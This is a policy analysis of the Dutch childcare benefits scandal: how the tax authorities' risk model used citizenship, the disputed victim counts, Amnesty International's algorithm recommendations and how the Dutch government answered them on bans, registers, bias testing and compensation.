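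The gap for the model narrowed by 2018, to a ratio of 5.74. The ratio for the high-benefit rule fell by about the same proportion, to 3.52, so the declining weight of the citizenship factor may not explain the model's narrower gap. One could test the factor's effect directly by removing the citizenship points from the old scorecards and checking who dropped out of the selected group. This is probably impossible, because the Benefits division says it cannot reconstruct the model's selections.

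The Institute did not yet need to know what caused the gap between people of foreign and Dutch descent, because the figures were enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. It considered the gap a distinction by race, disagreeing with the narrower reading that some draw from *Jyske Finans*. In its account of the study for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Institute explained that this presumption shifts the burden of proof in individual complaints to the Benefits division. The division can rebut it by showing that factors unrelated to origin caused the gap, or that its methods were objectively justified. The Institute's later opinions on individual complaints therefore depend on how each complainant was treated, and a finding of discrimination need not concern the risk model.

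Figures on the victims' origins are even less direct evidence of the citizenship factor's effect. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, found in 2022 that almost half of recognised victims were born outside the Netherlands. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* claims that the "overwhelming majority" had immigrant backgrounds, a broader category that includes children of immigrants. These figures show who suffered most from the whole affair, but they don't separate the effects of the model from those of the fraud investigations, or the effects of citizenship from those of poverty.

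### Explanations that combine the causes

A third group of writers blames both the law and the algorithm. A University of Antwerp case summary argues that automation magnified the flaws of a recovery process that was already disproportionate, and that officials' bias against foreigners shaped the examples used to train the model. This is plausible, but the summary also says that the authorities stopped benefits based on the algorithm's prediction without any human assessment, which the official documents contradict.

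The OpenGlobalRights article argues that the root cause was political. It says the tax authorities received a larger budget in 2013 on condition that they reduced fraud, and introduced the model shortly afterwards. It attributes both the strict rules and the algorithm to suspicion of people on benefits, especially immigrants. That could explain why both appeared, but not how much of the harm each caused.

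In February 2024, the parliamentary committee of inquiry into fraud policy (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening) also blamed all three branches of the state, concluding that they had been blind to people and to the law in a hardened political climate. According to the Benefits division's summary, the committee found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk factors and any correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. The committee also criticised the authorities for confusing errors with fraud.

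In December 2021 the government said that people with high scores had a greater chance of a large correction because officials then applied the law too strictly. This is the most convincing account of how the model did harm, though it may understate the model's reach. Contrary to an earlier letter, the state secretary admitted in April 2022 that a screening team involved in starting group fraud investigations had also received the scores. The accountancy firm PwC concluded in 2023 that this wider use had not directly led to corrections or to benefits being stopped.

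### The 2026 dispute over who was a victim

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. An NL Times article from 2026, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, summarises the investigation, which drew on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The compensation scheme had assumed that the authorities stopped these parents' benefits without first sending a letter. This counted as bias because it gave the parents no chance to respond. But records of the letters existed, and the government's audit service has since found those records reliable. NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials had ignored warnings because they feared being accused again of treating citizens unfairly.

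The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It replied that nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file, and that officials had widely assumed the letter records were incomplete. So the government had chosen to believe the parents.

Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reports that two children, now adults, from a family that had received about €690,000 in compensation sued for more. The Midden-Nederland district court found that the authorities had repeatedly asked their mother for evidence between 2007 and 2009, and that the reclaims were high but lawful. The family's lawyer called the reasoning too simplistic and said an appeal was likely. The family's debts arose years before the risk model existed.

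NRC's number depends partly on who counts as a victim. A warning letter is evidence against bias by officials, but a parent who received one could still have had to repay a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall. People who mainly blame the law might reasonably consider that parent wronged.

If NRC is right, the number of victims falls to 24,000 at most, and the 4,451 recognised victims whom the model had selected could make up as much as 19% of them instead of 10%. That assumes all 4,451 were real victims, which is unknown. The share of victims born abroad could also rise or fall. The Institute's selection rates would stay the same, because it studied everyone who received childcare benefit, whether or not they were later compensated.

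## What Amnesty recommended and what was done

*Xenophobic Machines* addresses nine recommendations to all states and two to the Netherlands alone. Amnesty International limited them to algorithms and their consequences, so none concerns the repayment rules that turned small shortfalls into ruinous debts.

| Group | What Amnesty asked for |
|---|---|
| General | A legal framework that prevents violations, monitors systems, holds people to account and offers remedies |
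| Bans | No black box systems in high-risk uses such as detecting benefit fraud |
| | No self-learning algorithms in operation where decisions have serious effects |
| | No nationality or ethnicity data, or proxies for them, in risk scoring |
| Safeguards | A public register of algorithms |
| | An explanation for the people affected, even where an official decides |
| | A binding human rights impact assessment |
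| | Oversight bodies with binding powers |
| Redress | Accessible remedies for people whose rights an algorithm has violated |
| | Netherlands: compensation for discrimination by the risk model |
| | Netherlands: ratification of Convention 108+, a European data protection treaty |

In its first reply, in October 2021, DG Toeslagen wrote that the Benefits division had begun working in a new way in 2019, and that much of the government's existing agenda on algorithms matched Amnesty's proposals. In July 2022, the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties) addressed each recommendation in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). Amnesty assessed the results in a November 2023 briefing titled *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023), or "Algorithm policy cannot prevent a new benefits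 scandal".

### The bans

The government adopted none of the three bans in its replies. It came closest on black box systems, which the ministry urged agencies to treat with caution. The ministry also pointed to existing guidelines, under which agencies should in principle avoid algorithms that are too complex to explain. But it counted a system as a black box only if it was too complex for anyone to fully reconstruct a result. By that definition the childcare model was probably not a black box, because it was secret rather than complex. Amnesty insisted in 2023 that a ban must cover secret systems as well as complex ones.

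Amnesty was concerned that a self-learning algorithm could start out fair and later learn to single out people with a migration background without anyone noticing. The ministry replied that existing law already provided the necessary safeguards, although algorithms that retrain themselves on their own output needed extra human control. Amnesty objected that the ministry had not said which law would stop an algorithm from changing in this way.

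This ban might not have stopped the childcare model. Staff retrained the model in batches, and the scorecard stayed the same between rounds. A ban on only those algorithms that change while in use would therefore miss it, while a ban on every model that an agency updates from experience would also forbid useful updates, such as the one that removed citizenship from the scorecard in 2018. In any case, analysts had proposed the citizenship factor themselves.

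Even an algorithm that does not learn can discriminate. Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and from 2012 the student finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to help decide whose living situation to check. Its simple, fixed rules were based on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home, not on nationality or ethnicity. In June 2023 journalists reported that DUO checked students with a migration background strikingly often, and the education minister stopped the algorithm. After an investigation by the accountancy firm PwC, the minister concluded that the checking process had discriminated indirectly, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The government apologised.

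Neither a ban on self-learning algorithms nor a ban on nationality data would have covered DUO's rules, though Amnesty's added phrase "or proxies thereof" might have. That phrase is hard to apply because many ordinary facts about people correlate with their origin. The Benefits division's high-benefit rule used only the amount a parent received, yet it selected parents of foreign descent far more often than others. Counting that amount as a proxy would extend the ban to nearly all risk profiling, but if it does not count, agencies need another test for which correlations are acceptable.

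The government and Amnesty disagree most openly about the use of nationality and ethnicity. In 2022 the ministry argued that the constitution already forbids discrimination, and that a distinction is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. Seven months later the court of appeal in The Hague decided a case that Amnesty and others had brought over border checks by the military police. Officers had used profiles such as the "Nigerian money smuggler", described as walking fast, dressing well and not looking Dutch. The court ruled that ethnicity may not be used to choose whom to check, even alongside other factors. The state did not appeal further, so the ruling is final.

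That rules out the "not the only factor" argument for ethnicity, but not for nationality, which the childcare model used. In February 2025 the ministry still maintained that nationality can be a legitimate criterion, and gave the example of visas, since a person's nationality determines whether they need one. This is a weak reply, because Amnesty objected to using nationality to predict who will break the rules. Visa officials do some of this too. According to Amnesty's 2023 briefing, a company working for the foreign ministry used an algorithm that flagged applicants of certain nationalities, including Surinamese, for closer examination.

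The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights moved closer to Amnesty's position in January 2025, when it tightened its guidance on risk profiling. The interior ministry described the changes that June in another *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The Institute now holds that nothing can justify a direct distinction by race when authorities look for rule-breakers, and it also rules out fully automated risk profiling for that purpose. It wants agencies to test for well-known proxies, including how recently a citizen service number was issued, which the childcare model had used in its risk scores.

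The ministry promised to promote the guidance, but did not turn it into a statutory ban. It was also studying whether to bring all government action under the general equal treatment act. People can already take complaints about race discrimination in benefits to the Institute, and the change would extend this to areas such as border checks and income tax.

### The lost right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an algorithm. As Amnesty reads it, this right applies only to fully automated decisions. On this reading, parents with low scores had a right to know how the childcare benefits algorithm worked, because the system approved them automatically. Parents with high scores had the most reason to ask, but they did not have this right because an official decided their cases.

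Amnesty therefore wanted governments to explain such systems however much a human is involved. For the same reason, it cared about Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, which gives people a right to know the reasoning behind the processing of their data. The Netherlands had signed the treaty but not ratified it. In July 2022 the ministry said the government was working on ratification and expected to send a bill to the Council of State, its legislative adviser, in the spring.

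The ministry mainly answered that Dutch authorities must give proper reasons for every decision, automated or not. It added that they may withhold details that would help people game the system, though courts and regulators must be able to see them. But the reasons for a decision do not explain why someone was selected for a check, so a parent who learns that a receipt was missing still does not know why the official asked for receipts.

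The Data Protection Authority took up automated selection in October 2024, in advice to the state secretary responsible for the tax authorities. It concluded that an agency may use an algorithm to choose files for an official without a specific law, because choosing a file is not yet a fully automated decision. The interior ministry lists the regulator's five conditions in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026):

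1. The agency investigates and prevents discrimination beforehand.
2. It tests for discrimination periodically.
3. Legal effects follow only after meaningful human intervention.
4. Selection has no other significant effects on the person.
5. If a decision follows, the person can know that selection took place.

The childcare model would have failed at least the first and fifth conditions. Amnesty found that the tax authorities had not assessed the human rights risks before using it, and parents did not know that an algorithm had selected them. It might also have failed the fourth, because new applicants had to wait for their money while an official checked the file. The fifth condition only partly fixes the problem Amnesty identified, because it lets people know that an algorithm selected them but not why.

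Agencies do not yet meet even that condition consistently. Two consultancies, Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners, interviewed public service agencies in 2025 about their selection tools. The agencies said that an official always handled a selected file before any decision, but that their decisions did not mention that a tool had selected the file, though some were working on this. The study was small, and the ministry warned against generalising from it. The researchers also suspected that agencies did not realise that some of their tools were selection tools. The ministry promised to inform parliament in October 2026 about possible changes to administrative law.

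### The register, impact assessments and oversight

The government launched a public algorithm register in December 2022 with just over 100 algorithms, and by November 2023 it held more than 200. Amnesty complained that registration was voluntary, that entries gave too little detail, and that the government planned exceptions for law enforcement, defence and intelligence. Many entries lacked information on a system's accuracy, training data or evaluation results, which outsiders need to tell whether an algorithm discriminates.

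Parliament asked for a compulsory register in October 2021. In February 2025 the ministry was still looking into it and conceded that the number of registered systems was limited. Central government bodies had agreed to publish at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

A voluntary register can miss algorithms that are in use. The Benefits division, for example, still uses an unregistered one called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance"), according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency story based on reporting by the newspaper de Volkskrant. Since 2022 the algorithm has looked for parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that staff can offer them help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the division had found most of them through the algorithm. Offering help is a much better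 use of a risk score than demanding documents from parents. But in May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws. Staff who investigate abuse could read the notes that counsellors made while helping parents, so a parent who asked for help could unknowingly give investigators evidence.

The interior ministry had a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, the IAMA, ready in 2021. In March 2022, parliament asked for agencies to complete one before using an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Amnesty complained in 2023 that the government seemed to be waiting for the EU's AI Act instead. By February 2025, the government had arranged for every new high-risk AI system in central government to be assessed this way, and wanted to make the requirement more binding for certain types of algorithm.

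The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many that public authorities use, and requires some users to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The ministry revised the IAMA in February 2026 to include those requirements. The ministry still described the assessment duty as forthcoming in the *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the annex to its June 2026 letter, and was waiting for the EU's template.

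Even when fully in force, the Act will not cover everything that Amnesty wanted to regulate. It applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, which may well exclude a short list of fixed rules like DUO's. The ministry is helping to develop a Dutch standard for testing profiling algorithms that the Act does not cover. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the strictest duties by using a simpler tool that can discriminate just as badly.

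The government set up an oversight directorate within the Data Protection Authority in January 2023. Amnesty called it a "paper tiger" because its job was to coordinate other regulators and identify risks, not to investigate agencies or punish them. That is a fair criticism of the directorate, but the Authority as a whole can fine agencies, as it did over the childcare benefits scandal. However, the Authority's powers come from data protection law, so a human rights problem that does not involve unlawful data use can still be left to a body that can only advise.

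### Testing for bias

Testing whether an algorithm selects one ethnic group more often than another requires data on people's ethnicity, so a careless ban on such data could prevent agencies from discovering the discrimination it is meant to stop. The ban Amnesty recommended applies to the data used to calculate risk scores, which leaves room for separate tests. But agencies have been unsure whether privacy law allows such tests.

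In a 2026 letter, the Data Protection Authority accepted that the tax authorities may use sensitive data they already lawfully hold to test their selection tools for bias (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*). They may do so only where strictly necessary and with extra protection for the people concerned. The permission is temporary, and the tax authorities must look for a lasting solution, possibly through experimental legislation.

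The regulator also said that if a test shows a tool selects too many people from one group, the tax authorities may not simply add group membership to the score to cancel the effect. Monterie adds that, according to the regulator, correcting bias can make a tool less accurate and must not make its results arbitrary. The letter gives no method for repairing a biased tool, which may be the harder problem.

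An agency can test whether its selection is uneven without receiving any sensitive data. In 2025 the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) developed the *Selectiviteitsscan* with Statistics Netherlands and the employee insurance agency UWV. According to the interior ministry, the scan links UWV's records on people with unemployment benefit to data at Statistics Netherlands on sex and migration background. UWV learns whether its selection is uneven but never sees anyone's background. The scan can also detect uneven selection by officials, which matters because their prejudices remain after an algorithm is removed.

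This seems the best answer to the conflict between banning sensitive data and testing for bias, but few agencies test systematically. The consultancies' study found that agencies had taken first steps but had not yet made testing a regular part of their work. In June 2026, thirteen years after the Benefits division began using its risk model, the ministry agreed that agencies needed a scientifically validated method.

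### Compensation

The compensation scheme of January 2021 did not cover discrimination by the risk model. According to Amnesty, parents could receive compensation for discrimination only if officials had also discriminated against them when handling their case. Many people the model had selected qualified for compensation for other wrongs.

Amnesty wanted separate compensation for parents whom the model had selected partly because they were not Dutch. In July 2022 the ministry acknowledged that the model had made some groups more likely to be checked without a sound basis, but it was still examining whether to pay anyone for that. It also ordered an outside investigation into who had used the model's scores. A later study by the Benefits division found no sign that officials had treated cases more harshly when the model had selected them. This weakens the case for large payments based on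 what happened after selection, but it does not address Amnesty's complaint that a discriminatory check is itself wrong.

Deciding whom to pay would also be hard. Some parents without Dutch citizenship would have had a high score even if the model had not scored citizenship, and the Benefits division cannot reconstruct the model's selections to find out which. The practical solution would be to pay a modest fixed sum to every non-Dutch parent whom the model selected while it scored citizenship. That would include some people for whom the factor made no difference, but requiring proof from each parent would penalize them for gaps in the government's records.

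For other victims of algorithms, the ministry relied on the courts. A civil court can award damages or stop the government from using a system. One stopped the use of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The ministry admitted that groups sometimes struggle to finance such cases and was looking into a litigation fund. The right to sue is also of little use to people who do not know that an algorithm selected them.

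### From one model to government checks in general

Amnesty has since come to treat the childcare model as part of a wider problem in Dutch government. Its 2023 briefing lists similar systems used by other public bodies. Rotterdam scored social assistance recipients on characteristics such as language skills, sex and neighbourhood. Until 2017, a police tool for predicting violence gave higher scores to people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background. Amnesty's *Etnisch profileren is overheidsbreed probleem* (March 2024) extended the argument to checks by the police, border guards, municipalities and the tax authorities. Its eighteen recommendations go beyond those of 2021. Amnesty now wants authorities to choose people for checks at random by default, unless there are concrete signs that a particular person has broken a rule.

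The government rejected that. Officials can check only a small share of files, and the ministry argued that random checks waste their time and bother people who follow the rules. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of applications contain a serious error. Officials who choose at random need 4,000 checks to find 200 errors, and they bother 3,800 people who made none. If they use a risk model to pick out a group in which 20% of applications contain a serious error, they can find 200 errors with 1,000 checks and bother only 800 people who made none. Risk selection can also help applicants by letting officials correct mistakes before a debt builds up.

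But if most of those 800 people belong to the same minority, that group may bear more of the burden than under random checks, even though the total is smaller. The 20% figure must also be accurate, and a model trained on skewed past checks can look more accurate than it is. Random samples are the obvious way to find out. The two sides disagree less on this than it seems, because the ministry accepts random checks as a supplement to risk selection and a means of validating it.

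DUO has checked students at random since its old method failed, with exceptions for some vulnerable groups. The government considers this unsustainable because home visits to randomly chosen students find too little misuse. It wants a new form of risk-based selection, and parliament has voted against ruling that out in advance.

A state commission on discrimination and racism has been comparing the costs and benefits of the two methods, and has published a report on data-driven profiling, *Principes voor profilering*. In a June 2026 letter, the ministry said it took the commission's concerns extremely seriously and promised a separate response. It also called risk selection tools valuable for fast and efficient public services, and set out plans to improve the safeguards while agencies continue to use the tools.
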